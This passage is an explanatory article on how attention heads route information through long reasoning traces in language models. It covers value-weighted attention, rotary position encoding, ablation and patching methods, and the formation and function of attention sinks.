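# Attention heads that route information across long reasoning traces

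## How attention heads carry information through a reasoning trace

Attention heads are the parts of a large language model that move information from one place in a text to another. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes it one token at a time. Before answering a hard question, many current models write out their working, such as a plan, some algebra, or a correction. This text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. It can run to thousands of tokens, and an early result can affect the end only if some mechanism carries it forward.

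Anyone with access to a model's internals can record which earlier positions each attention head reads from and how heavily. Some heads put most of their attention on a few positions. This may mean that the reasoning depends on the content at those positions, but the arithmetic of attention can also produce concentrated patterns that have little to do with the text. Telling the two cases apart takes some knowledge of that arithmetic.

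### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017). A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers, 512 of them in the original model) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a set of attention heads, which read from other positions, and a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. Both add their results to each position's vector. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the newest position into a probability for every next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

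In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running total at each position the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. Whatever a layer writes into it stays available to every later layer unless one of them cancels it out. Attention heads are the only route from one position to another inside the network. In the paper's example, a transformer without attention could still learn that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack", since that takes only the current token, but nothing earlier in the text could influence its prediction.

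Attention heads give information many routes through a reasoning trace. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a reasoning model with 1,920 heads, 40 in each of its 48 layers.

### Where a head looks and what it writes

At every position, each head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at the current position with the keys at earlier ones to set its attention weights, and the values are the material it then collects. Vaswani and colleagues stack the queries, keys and values of all positions into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ and write the whole operation as

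$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The product $QK^{T}$ holds a score for every pair of positions, which is the dot product of one position's query with the other's key. The score is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. Each query and key has $d$ entries (64 in the original model). Scores spread more widely as $d$ grows because the dot product sums more terms, and dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ offsets this. If the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the score has variance $d$ before the division and 1 after it.

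Softmax turns each row of scores into attention weights by taking the exponential of every score and dividing by the total, so the weights are positive and sum to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 give the same weights, because only the differences between scores matter. A head's weights therefore still sum to one when it has no good match. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recounts a common explanation of attention sinks that starts from this fact.

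Models that generate text also apply a causal mask, which sets the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax. Because the exponential of minus infinity is zero, those positions get no attention weight, and each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it.

Elhage and colleagues point out that an attention head's computation has two halves that can be studied separately. The query and key matrices determine which positions the head attends to. The value matrix, together with an output matrix that maps the result back to the full width of the residual stream, determines what the head writes from those positions. They suggest a thought experiment in which one runs the model once, saves every attention weight, and then runs it again with those weights frozen. In the second run, the heads use only the value-output half. Two heads with identical attention weights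 could do quite different jobs. One might copy the word it attends to, while the other passes along only that the word was plural. A map of attention weights, the usual picture in papers on this subject, covers only the query-key half.

### How much a head moves

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, turned that gap into a measurement, which they call norm-based analysis. They rewrite a head's output at position $i$ as

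$$y_i=\sum_{j}\alpha_{i,j}\,f(x_j)$$

where $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$, and $f(x_j)$ is the vector at position $j$ after the value and output matrices have transformed it. Each position supplies one term of the sum. The length of that term, $\lVert\alpha_{i,j} f(x_j)\rVert$, is the value-weighted contribution, and it measures how much the head takes from there.

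Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.90 to a position whose transformed value vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.10 to a second position whose transformed value vector has length 3. Their contributions have lengths 0.90 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.10 × 3 = 0.30. The second position contributes more than three times as much as the first, even though a plot of the weights would show the head attending mostly to the first.

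Kobayashi and colleagues observed this in BERT, an older language model that reads text in both directions, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier work had found that BERT's heads give very large weights to the separator token that marks the end of a passage. The transformed vectors at those tokens were short, and the larger the weight, the shorter the vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69, against −0.06 for ordinary tokens). Most of the apparent attention to separators therefore moved very little information. BERT does not write reasoning traces, so the numbers do not carry over to models that do, but the algebra holds for any softmax attention head.

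Something similar matters in reasoning models. Chang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Aware Stochastic KV Cache Eviction for Reasoning Models*, looked at the value vectors that Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, stores while solving school mathematics problems. A few tokens had values with an abnormally wide range. When the researchers deleted those tokens from the model's memory, accuracy fell to 14.3%, which was 38.9 points worse than deleting tokens at random, and the model tended to go round in loops without reaching an answer. (They measured the raw value vector, before the output matrix, so this is a cousin of the Kobayashi measure and not the same thing.)

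Length is only a rough measure. It ignores direction, so two large contributions that point in opposite directions can cancel. It also doesn't show whether any later layer uses what the head wrote.

### Position and memory

Apart from the mask, nothing in the attention formula depends on word order. Shuffle the earlier vectors and their scores stay the same. Models therefore add position information, most commonly through rotary position encoding, according to *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026). Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, proposed the method. It takes the entries of each query and key in pairs, treats each pair as an arrow on a flat plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. In the dot product only the difference between the two angles survives:

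$$(R^{i}q)^{T}(R^{j}k)=q^{T}R^{\,j-i}k$$

Here $R$ is the rotation for one step, $i$ is the position of the query, and $j$ is the position of the key. For a given query and key, the score depends only on the distance between the tokens.

The pairs turn at very different speeds. In the standard setting, the fastest pair turns by one radian per token and the slowest by about a ten-thousandth of a radian (Barbero, Vitvitskyi et al., *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, 2024). Over 4,000 tokens, the fastest pair completes more than 600 full turns, while the slowest moves by roughly 0.4 radians, or 23 degrees.

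Barbero and colleagues argue that this scheme does not generally weaken the link between tokens as the distance between them grows. The RoFormer paper presented such weakening as an advantage, but it would make it harder for heads to use information from early in a long reasoning trace. Barbero and colleagues prove that for any query and any chosen distance, some key makes attention peak at exactly that distance, and that with random queries and keys the average score is zero at every distance. In Gemma 7B, a Google model, they found a few heads that use the fast pairs to attend to a fixed position such as the previous token. Most of the model's heads rely on the slow pairs, which the researchers suspect carry meaning. They also prove that matching through the slow pairs cannot stay reliable over very long contexts, since even a slow rotation adds up, so a head can read far back but does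 so less dependably as the text grows.

The causal mask prevents tokens from attending to later ones, so later text never changes the keys and values of earlier tokens. The model can therefore compute these once and store them in the KV cache. *Beyond Speedup* (2026) describes the cache as holding the keys and values of all past tokens at every layer, so at each step the model computes new ones only for the newest token. *ZoomR* (2026) notes that each token still takes more computation to produce than the last, because its query is compared with every stored key.

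Cache entries never change, which matters for routing. The token at position 300 leaves a key and a value that reflect the first 300 tokens. If the model needs that information at position 4,000, the new query has to match a key computed long before the need arose. *AbridgeKV* (2026), which compresses the cache in blocks of 512 tokens, faces a harsher form of the same problem because the model has to write each summary before later reasoning determines which of its contents are needed.

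### Why a long trace makes routing matter

Bogdan and colleagues collected 20 traces from their model on ten difficult mathematics problems. The traces averaged 144.2 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Longer traces are common; Chang and colleagues report that reasoning models can generate more than 10,000 tokens in reply to a mathematics question of fewer than 200 tokens. By the end of such a trace, about 98% of the tokens the heads can attend to are the model's own.

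Writing out intermediate results lets a model's lower layers use what its higher layers computed. A head in layer 5 reads only what the first four layers computed at earlier positions. If the model computes a result in layer 30, heads in later layers can read it, but heads in lower layers cannot. Once the model writes the result as a token, it enters at the bottom of the stack, and every layer can use it. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes the written steps as an external memory from which the model retrieves intermediate results.

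Distance alone does little to hinder an attention head. It can move information from token 300 to token 4,000 in one step, whereas in a recurrent network, the older design that transformers replaced, that information would have to survive thousands of successive updates. "Attention Is All You Need" (Vaswani et al.) gives this as one of the reasons for using attention.

Selecting the right token is the harder part. Suppose a head has one good match and many equally poor ones. For the good match to receive half of the attention, its score has to exceed the others by 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 100) if there are 100 poor matches, and by 9.2 if there are 10,000. A query and key that match well enough to get most of the attention in a short text can therefore get little of it in a long trace, because the many small exponentials in the denominator add up. Heads with sharply concentrated attention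 look like a solution to this problem, and some of them may well be one.

### Testing whether anything depends on a head

Attention weights and value-weighted contributions both describe what a head does, but researchers have to intervene on the head to learn whether the model's output depends on it. Researchers have long disputed whether attention weights alone explain anything.

In head ablation, the crudest intervention, the experimenter replaces a head's output with zero, or with its average over many texts, and measures how much worse the model does. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for the network. In principle, ablation removes one head's contribution without changing the others in the same layer, because the layer's attention output is the sum of its heads'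 outputs.

It is easy to ablate something other than the intended head. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) audited existing code that zeroed a head-sized slice of the layer's output after the output matrix had mixed all the heads, so the slice did not correspond to a single head. On GPT-2 small, an early model with 144 heads, the effects measured this way had almost no correlation with those of a correct ablation (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

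Even a correct ablation needs a control, because damage to any part of a network can hurt performance. A matched control ablates the same number of comparison heads, usually from the same layers. Huang gave GPT-2 sequences of four random words followed by a repeat of the first three, so that the correct next word was the fourth. Huang used half of the examples to pick the five heads whose removal hurt most, and the other half to test them. Removing one of the five reduced the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average, which cut its probability to about two-thirds of its original value. The average reduction was 0.051 for heads drawn at random from the same layers, and none of 1,000 such draws had as large an effect as the chosen five.

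Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, used the same kind of control on a task closer to the present subject. They asked models to count records scattered through a long passage and answer directly, without writing a reasoning trace. When they ablated the heads that attended most broadly to the records, the count in Qwen3-8B shifted by 54.5% of the true number, against 4.0% for random heads from the same layers. In Gemma-4-E4B the figures were 24.7% and 6.0%. The gap is much narrower in Gemma, and the control is needed to estimate how much of the 24.7% shift came from the general damage of removing any heads.

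Activation patching is more precise. The experimenter replaces part of the model's internal state with the state from a run on a different text. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains such methods to non-experts, uses the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on the first prompt and saves its internal vectors. On the second prompt, the model answers "Rome". The experimenter then reruns the second prompt, but overwrites the vector at one layer and position with the saved one. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that vector carried the information about which landmark the prompt named.

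Repeating the procedure layer by layer can show when information leaves a position. Shan and colleagues replaced the records in their passages with ordinary text, then patched the original vectors back into the records' positions. At the first layer, this had an effect of 47% to 50% on the count, by their measure. Past layer 23 in Qwen and layer 18 in Gemma, the effect was less than 5%, most likely because heads had already collected what they needed from those positions.

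The direction of a patch also matters. Putting a good vector into a spoiled run tests whether that vector is enough to restore the behaviour, while putting a spoiled vector into a good run tests whether the behaviour needs it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the answers can differ. If either of two components is enough to produce the behaviour, spoiling only one changes nothing. Reasoning traces contain a lot of this redundancy. A model that states an interim result and repeats it twenty sentences later may need only one of the two statements.

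### Important content, artifacts and the kinds of head

Content is functionally important if changing or removing it alters the later reasoning or the answer. This doesn't depend on how much attention the content receives, since a sentence could be functionally important with little attention from any one head, or receive a great deal and make no difference.

An architectural artifact is an attention pattern that results from the model's design or training dynamics rather than the content of the text. The causal mask can produce one by itself. If a head ignores content and spreads its attention evenly over every token the mask allows, the first token in a 4,000-token trace receives a total of about 8.9 units of attention. This is because every later token can attend to it, and the earliest of those divide their attention among only a few tokens. The token at position 2,000 receives about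 0.7 units and the last token 0.00025. A plot of total attention received that doesn't correct for this would make the opening of the trace look like the most important part.

One term applies to content and the other to patterns, so both can be true of the same place in a trace. A head might attend heavily to the opening of every trace because of how the model is designed, and the opening of a particular trace might also state the plan that the rest follows. If the attention pattern is shown to be an artifact, it is no longer evidence that the text is important, but the text may still be important.

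Four names recur in research on concentrated attention, and the first of them strictly belongs to a position and not to a head:

- An attention sink is a position, often the first token, that draws heavy attention whatever it says, and many heads rest most of their weight there.
- An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to what came after it.
- A retrieval head attends to a relevant passage far back in the context and helps to copy it into the output.
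- A receiver head is one whose long-range attention in a reasoning trace falls mostly on a few earlier sentences.

Labels such as "retrieval head" and "induction head" describe behaviour, and one head can fit more than one of them. *HeadMem* (2026) identified retrieval heads in several models and tested them on random token sequences shown twice, a standard check for induction. The retrieval heads in a Llama model scored 0.195 on average, against 0.023 for its other heads. Those in Qwen2.5 worked differently when looking up the words of a question in a text, attending to the matching word itself rather than to what followed it.

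## Attention sinks and how they form

In most language models, the first token draws heavy attention whatever it says, which makes it an attention sink. To count sinks, researchers need a cut-off for "heavy". Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, proposed one that later studies have adopted. For each head, they average the attention weight that the tokens of a text give to the first token:

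$$\alpha_1=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}A_{i,1}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $A_{i,1}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position 1. A head has a sink if the average of $A_{i,1}$ over all $T$ positions exceeds 0.3, and a model's score is the share of its heads with a sink.

Gu and colleagues used texts of 64 tokens. At that length, a head that spread its attention evenly over every token the causal mask allows would average about 0.07, so their threshold of 0.3 is roughly four times what the mask alone produces. They admit that there is no principled way to choose the threshold, and they picked this one because it was strict and not too sensitive to text length.

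In Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, 99.0% of heads passed on ordinary text and 91.2% passed on tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. The random-token result is stronger evidence that heads attend to the first token regardless of its content, as the definition requires. In ordinary text, the first word's meaning might explain the attention it receives, but that explanation is unlikely for random tokens.

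The survey by Su and colleagues describes a different rule, which adds up the attention each token receives and counts the token as a sink if the total is far above the average, for example 1,000 times the average. Each token's attention weights sum to 1, so the average total received is also 1, and with that threshold no token in a text shorter than 1,000 tokens can qualify. A sink must receive an average of 25% of each token's attention in a trace of 4,000 tokens, but 10% in a trace of 10,000. The rule therefore becomes easier to meet as a trace grows, whereas Gu and colleagues found that fewer heads meet their rule on longer texts. Applied to the same attention weights, the two rules could lead to different conclusions about whether a head has a sink.

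### What broke when the first tokens left the cache

The term "attention sink" comes from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023), which aimed to keep chatbots running through conversations too long to fit in their memory. Keeping only the most recent tokens in the KV cache saves space, but this failed as soon as the first few tokens dropped out. Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 on a 65,000-token book when its cache held only the latest 1,024 tokens. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.) When the cache held the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, perplexity was 5.40.

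The first four tokens of a book matter a great deal to how the model handles a sentence tens of thousands of tokens later. The model needed something in those positions, but the content made almost no difference. Perplexity was 5.60 when line breaks replaced the original four tokens.

The collapse happens because softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one. If the first token holds 75% of the attention and then disappears from the cache, each remaining weight becomes four times as large, and the head writes four times as much from ordinary tokens as before.

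Removing the initial tokens from the cache hurt some models much more than others. Perplexity rose from 12.12 with one initial token to 17.90 with none for Falcon-7B, from 14.99 to 460 for MPT-7B, and from 11.88 to 3,360 for Llama-2-7B. With four initial tokens, Llama-2-7B's perplexity was 9.59. Xiao and colleagues suspect that models use several initial tokens because their training texts did not all begin with the same one. A small model they trained with a dedicated token at the start of every text needed only that token.

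The StreamingLLM method kept models stable over 4 million tokens of text, but it didn't extend how far back they could retrieve information. In one test, a Llama-2 model with a 2,048-token cache had to report a fact from earlier in its input. It was right 75% of the time when the fact was 1,840 tokens back and never when it was 2,300 tokens back. The first four tokens were in the cache in both cases, and they kept the model fluent but provided no information about the text missing from the cache.

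### Why a sink must strengthen as a trace grows

Suppose the first token has a score of 8 and 999 other tokens have a score of 0. The first token's share of the attention is

$$\frac{e^{8}}{e^{8}+999}=\frac{2981}{3980}\approx 0.75$$

With 9,999 others, the same score gives it 2,981/12,980, or about 23%. The same dilution weakens any good match in a long trace.

To keep its 75%, the first token would need a score of 10.3. Each tenfold increase in length adds another 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) to the lead it needs. Its stored key cannot change, so the lead can grow only if later queries match that key better or the other tokens' scores fall. Xiao and colleagues found that, outside the bottom two layers of Llama-2-7B, the 4,096th token often gave more than half its attention to the first token. If all the other tokens had equal scores, that would take a lead of 8.3. The lead in practice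 may be smaller, because scores vary and tokens with very low scores hardly count. A sink's share may fall towards the end of a long reasoning trace through dilution alone, so the fall doesn't show that the head is attending to more useful tokens.

### From first token to sink

Researchers have traced the formation of a sink most closely in Llama-2-7B. It starts with the causal mask, which lets the first token attend only to itself, so each head in the first layer returns that token's own value vector. Later tokens get a weighted average of several value vectors, which lowers the variance. If a head averages 100 unrelated vectors evenly, the variance of each entry falls to a hundredth. In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call the resulting gap in variance between the first token and the rest the variance discrepancy. When they measured variance on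 random tokens, it dropped sharply immediately after the first position.

An early feed-forward network then turns this difference into very large values. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as an entry in a token's vector that is larger than 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In Llama-2-7B, the largest was 2,622, while the median was 0.2. A layer's output for a short text had about 40,000 entries, of which at most four were massive. These were always in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

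Li and colleagues trace much of this amplification to one neuron, number 7890, which has unusually large weights. It responds strongly to the first token and very little to the others, and its output goes mostly into a few dimensions. One of these is 2533, which Sun and colleagues had already identified. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (a different Sun), describe the same step algebraically. The feed-forward network multiplies two projections of its input. In the affected dimensions, both projections pick out nearly the same direction $s$, so for an input $h$ the output is approximately

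$$\lambda\,(s^{\top}h)^2$$

where $\lambda$ is a very large constant. An input that lines up twice as well with $s$ gives four times the output, so the network amplifies the first token enormously and most other tokens hardly at all. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, narrow the trigger to a single channel of the network's input, at a position that is fixed for each model. When the value in that channel is extreme enough, massive activations appear.

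These massive activations then stay in the residual stream for most of the network. Llama-2-7B has 64 blocks, counting each attention layer and each feed-forward network as one block. The fourth block writes them, and the 62nd removes them by writing similar values with the opposite sign.

In between, every attention layer starts by rescaling each token's vector to a standard size. One or two entries account for nearly all of the first token's size, so the rescaling shrinks the rest almost to zero. Li and colleagues call this imbalance dimension disparity, and they found that the largest entry of the first token's vector was 263 times the average after rescaling. Very little information about the token itself remains, so its key is nearly the same for any text.

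The sink token's key gets high attention scores because of its direction. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key in Llama 3 8B is shorter than other keys, which on its own would make its scores smaller, but the other tokens' queries point in much the same direction as the key, and this outweighs its shortness. In Llama-2-7B, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that scores were mostly negative for ordinary tokens and slightly positive for tokens with massive activations. That gap is enough for the tokens with massive activations to receive most of the attention. Some heads have no sink because their queries are no more closely aligned with the sink token's key than with ordinary keys.

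The sink's value vector is also short, like those at BERT's separator tokens, so the sink adds little to the attention output despite the attention it gets. In Llama-2-7B, its contribution was almost identical at every position and similar across texts.

The massive activations themselves are far from dispensable. When Sun and colleagues set the four in Llama-2-7B to zero, average accuracy on five sets of questions fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary entries did no harm. Setting the four to their average over other texts gave 68.94%. The model depends heavily on these numbers but not on anything the current text adds to them. (Whether it also needs the attention they attract is a separate question.)

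### Making a sink somewhere else

If the first token becomes a sink because it attends only to itself and so its output isn't averaged across tokens, any other token restricted in the same way should become one too. Li and colleagues changed the mask in Llama-2-7B so that a token about ten places into the text could attend only to itself, and it became a new sink. They also produced a sink without changing the mask, by exaggerating how far that token's attention output differed from the average output. Multiplying the whole output by the same factor did not produce a sink, so the output's size alone isn't the cause. Changing the mask and exaggerating the difference also produced sinks in Llama 3 8B.

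This helps to explain an odd result from Gu and colleagues. When they gave Llama and Mistral models a text consisting of one repeated token, no head passed the 0.3 threshold. Averaging identical vectors gives the same vector, so every position ends up in the same state as the first, with the same massive activations, and attention spreads across all of them. In GPT-2 XL, which adds a different learned vector at each position, 62% of heads still passed.

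Which token comes first hardly matters. Sun and colleagues (2026) placed each of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens at the start of a text, and 99.65% of them developed massive activations. They rarely did so in later positions. The main exceptions are full stops and line breaks, because in the early layers many heads at these tokens attend mostly to the token itself. These heads therefore take in little from earlier tokens, much as the causal mask stops the first token from attending to any others.

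### More than one way to build a sink

The chain from variance to sink describes Llama models well, but sinks form differently in GPT-2. Its queries contain a learned constant, the query bias, which raises or lowers each key's score by the same amount for every query. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) found that this constant strongly favours the first position. The first feed-forward network converts that position's encoding into massive activations, and the key matrix maps them onto the direction of the query bias.

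They tested each link on 300 passages of prose, mathematics and code. The table shows the average attention from tokens in the second half of each passage to the passage's first token.

| Change to GPT-2 | Attention to first token |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.563 |
| Zero the first token's word vector | 0.561 |
| Use the second position's encoding at the first position | 0.017 |
| Swap the two positions' raw encodings after the first feed-forward network | 0.557 |
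| Swap their processed encodings at the same point | 0.035 |
| Remove all query biases | 0.251 |
| Zero the three key-matrix columns that read the massive activations | 0.367 |
| Zero three random key-matrix columns | 0.563 |

Nearly all of the first token's contribution comes from its position, once the feed-forward network has processed it, and none comes from its word. Removing every position encoding reduced the figure to 0.099, even though the mask still prevented the first token from averaging over other tokens. The variance account therefore can't fully explain sinks in GPT-2, although removing all position information must disturb the model in other ways too. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that other models form sinks without query biases, without feed-forward networks or without position encodings, and conclude that no single circuit is responsible.

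*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* provides the strongest evidence for this. It trained a series of 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing one design choice at a time. The standard model had sinks in 46.0% of its heads, and its largest activation was 3,818. Adding a normalization step after each block cut the largest activation to 520 but left sinks in 44.7% of heads. Replacing normalization with a function that squashes each entry separately cut the largest activation to 153 and raised the share of heads with sinks to 61.0%. Standard models form sinks through massive activations, but models can learn to form sinks without massive activations.

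Softmax and the mask don't make sinks inevitable either. Shrinking each head from 128 dimensions to 8 cut the share of heads with sinks to 4.1%, probably because small heads have too little room to keep the sink's key apart from the others. The length of the training text mattered just as much. Training only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096 cut the share to 13.0%, and using only positions 2,048 to 4,096 cut it to 1.2%. Sinks have to be produced by training, and they form early. In a small Llama-style model, Gu and colleagues saw them emerge between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of a run of 20,000.

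The layer at which a sink forms can also depend on the prompt. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) compared prompts at the same layer of the same model, before any sink had appeared. They found that the way differences between token vectors were spread over the available directions helped predict which prompts would soon form a sink, most clearly two to three layers ahead. In Qwen3, 10 prompts formed sinks at layer 3 and 40 formed them at layer 7, but by a strict criterion the jump in extreme activations came at layer 6 for both groups, so in the first group the sink formed before the jump.

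Yang and Song then altered the spread directly, after a layer had computed its attention. Later sinks weakened by 0.008 in Qwen2.5 and 0.015 in GLM-Z1, relative to random changes of equal size, and strengthened by 0.056 in GPT-OSS. Because the direction of the effect differs between models and two of the effects are tiny, the spread seems more likely to be one influence on sinks than their cause.

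### Sinks that appear later in the trace

A reasoning trace can also contain sinks thousands of tokens from its start. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, searched traces on competition mathematics problems for tokens whose vectors pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the first token's. In a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model, they found such tokens, which they call secondary sinks, at positions such as 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530. Full stops and line breaks that become sinks in the same early layer as the first token count as primary sinks.

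In the DeepSeek model, these tokens look ordinary until layer 22 of 48, where the feed-forward network adds a large vector in the sink direction. Preparation starts earlier, since the future sinks had already formed a cluster separate from similar tokens by layer 19. Replacing their activations with average ones in the early layers often prevented the sink, and this worked better at later layers within that range.

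Secondary sinks draw less attention than the first token. They lasted between 2 and 22 layers, while a first-token sink persists through almost the whole network. Those created by larger vectors were stronger and lasted longer. Secondary sinks emerge in the middle layers, where the first-token sink is weakest, and Wong and colleagues suggest that they compensate for this weakness. The only evidence for this so far is that the two changes happen at the same depth.

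The number of secondary sinks varies widely between models. The researchers gave the same 30 traces, all written by the DeepSeek model, to many other models. The DeepSeek model had 75 secondary sinks, or two to three per trace. Qwen3-32B had 33,727, more than 1,100 per trace, and Llama-3.1-8B had none. Qwen2-7B had 7, while its mathematics-trained version had 68,709, which the researchers take as a sign that secondary sinks support reasoning. That inference is weak because the mathematics version also uses a different rotary setting, with a base of 10,000 instead of 1,000,000, and because a DeepSeek reasoning model built on Llama had no secondary sinks.

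Secondary sinks make attention maps of reasoning traces, including those of receiver heads, harder to interpret than first-token sinks do. A researcher can leave the first token out of the analysis, but a secondary sink can appear in any sentence and make that sentence look important. In Qwen3-14B, about 20% of secondary sinks were line breaks, another 20% were spaces and 14% were the digit 1. Wong and colleagues class all of these as uninformative. This is plausible for a line break, but a 1 in the middle of a calculation may be a result that later steps need. They judged the tokens by type and leave open how secondary sinks affect the text a model generates next.

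## Whether attention sinks do useful work

The causal mask, softmax and the course of training explain why the first token becomes a sink, but not whether the model uses it. A pattern can begin as an architectural artifact and later acquire a function, because the rest of the network adjusts to it during training. For example, Ran-Milo and colleagues traced GPT-2's sink to the encoding of the first position, but this doesn't show whether the heads need to attend there.

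Researchers can test whether a trained model depends on its attention sinks by removing them, and whether models need sinks at all by training one without them. The Llama models that collapsed when Xiao and colleagues dropped the first tokens from the cache clearly depended on those tokens, but a model built differently might not. A model can also depend on a sink even if the sink's content is unimportant, since line breaks worked almost as well as the original words.

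### Switching a head off

Many heads do a narrow job that is useful at only some tokens. At every other token, softmax still makes the head's attention weights sum to one, so the head has to attend to something. If it gives nearly all its attention to a token with a value vector close to zero, it writes almost nothing to the residual stream. Su and colleagues call this the no-op theory, after the programming term for an instruction that does nothing.

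Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, examined an attention head in the first layer of Gemma 7B. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise it attends to the special token that opens every text. In the example, the opening token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest, so the head makes a large update after an apostrophe and hardly any otherwise.

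*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) describes a second case, a head that Tianyu Guo and colleagues found in Llama 2-7B. The head attends to many different tokens in computer code from GitHub, but on Wikipedia text its attention collapses onto the first position. Researchers call a head in that state dormant. A head can be dormant on some text and active on other text, so testing an ablation only on Wikipedia could make this head look useless.

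The sink's effect on a head has a simple form. Suppose the first token's value is exactly zero. The head's output is then the average it would have produced from the other tokens alone, multiplied by the share of attention that the first token did not take. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) writes that share as

$$1-A_{i,1}=\sigma\Big(\log\sum_{j\ge 2}e^{s_{i,j}}-s_{i,1}\Big)$$

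Here $s_{i,j}$ is the score of token $j$ at position $i$, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. An ordinary sink therefore acts as a gate on the head. In the earlier example, where a score of 8 gave the first token 75% of the attention, the gate is 25% open. If one of the other tokens matches the query with a score of 12, the gate opens to 98%, and nearly all the attention goes to that token.

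The sink becomes a less effective gate as a trace grows, because the other tokens together draw more attention away from it. At ten times the length, 77% of the head's attention goes to those tokens even though none of them match, and the head writes a blurred average of the whole trace.

### Limiting how far tokens mix

Barbero and colleagues (2025) argue that attention sinks are useful because they keep many heads inactive, which slows the mixing of information between tokens. Every attention layer does some of this mixing, and repeated averaging makes the tokens' vectors more alike. In a simplified transformer without residual connections or nonlinear steps, the differences between tokens shrink exponentially with depth. Real transformers resist this better, but the researchers argue that deep models reading long texts still risk mixing too much.

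They support the argument with a bound on how strongly a small change to token $i$ at the input can affect token $j$ after $L$ layers:

$$\left\|\frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}}\right\|\le C^{L}\sum_{\text{paths }i\to j}\bar\alpha^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}}\cdots\bar\alpha^{(1)}_{k_1,i}$$

A change at token $i$ can reach token $j$ through many chains of intermediate tokens $k$, with one token per layer. The strength of each chain is the product of the weights $\bar\alpha$ along it, where each weight adds up the attention from all heads in a layer plus a term for the residual connection. $C$ limits how much any one layer can amplify a change. Attention to the sink leaves less for the links between ordinary tokens, so the sum over chains shrinks. The result is only an upper limit on how much the change can affect token $j$, and the derivation ignores how changing a token also alters the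 attention weights.

To test the idea, the researchers changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect on the other tokens. The effect spread much further when they left out the opening token, and the attention maps became smoother. But Gemma was trained with that token in place, so some of the extra sensitivity may come from giving the model a kind of input it wasn't trained on.

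If this account is right, sinks should also be more common in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. Using a stricter threshold of 0.8 for a head's average attention to the first token, Barbero and colleagues found sinks in 46.0% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B, 73.5% in the 70B model and 78.3% in the 405B model. In small models of about 120 million parameters, sinks were almost absent after training on texts of 128 tokens and much more common after training on longer texts. Both results fit the prediction, but the 405B model has 16,128 heads and may also just have more specialized heads that a given prompt doesn't use.

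In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, sinks became much rarer when training used only predictions from late positions, all of which have a long context. This fits less well with the idea that long contexts are enough to make sinks necessary, since sinks should then have become more common.

Barbero and colleagues' training runs show that a model can depend heavily on attention sinks even though, at least among small models, others do equally well with far fewer. One small model, trained with the same special token always in first position, had sinks in 90.8% of its heads and a validation loss of 2.69. Without the token, its sinks vanished and the loss rose to 7.56, which takes perplexity from about 15 to about 1,900. Two other models, trained so that tokens could attend only within their own document, both reached a loss of 2.67, but one had sinks in 28.2% of its heads and the other in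 83.3%.

### A proof that some tasks require a sink

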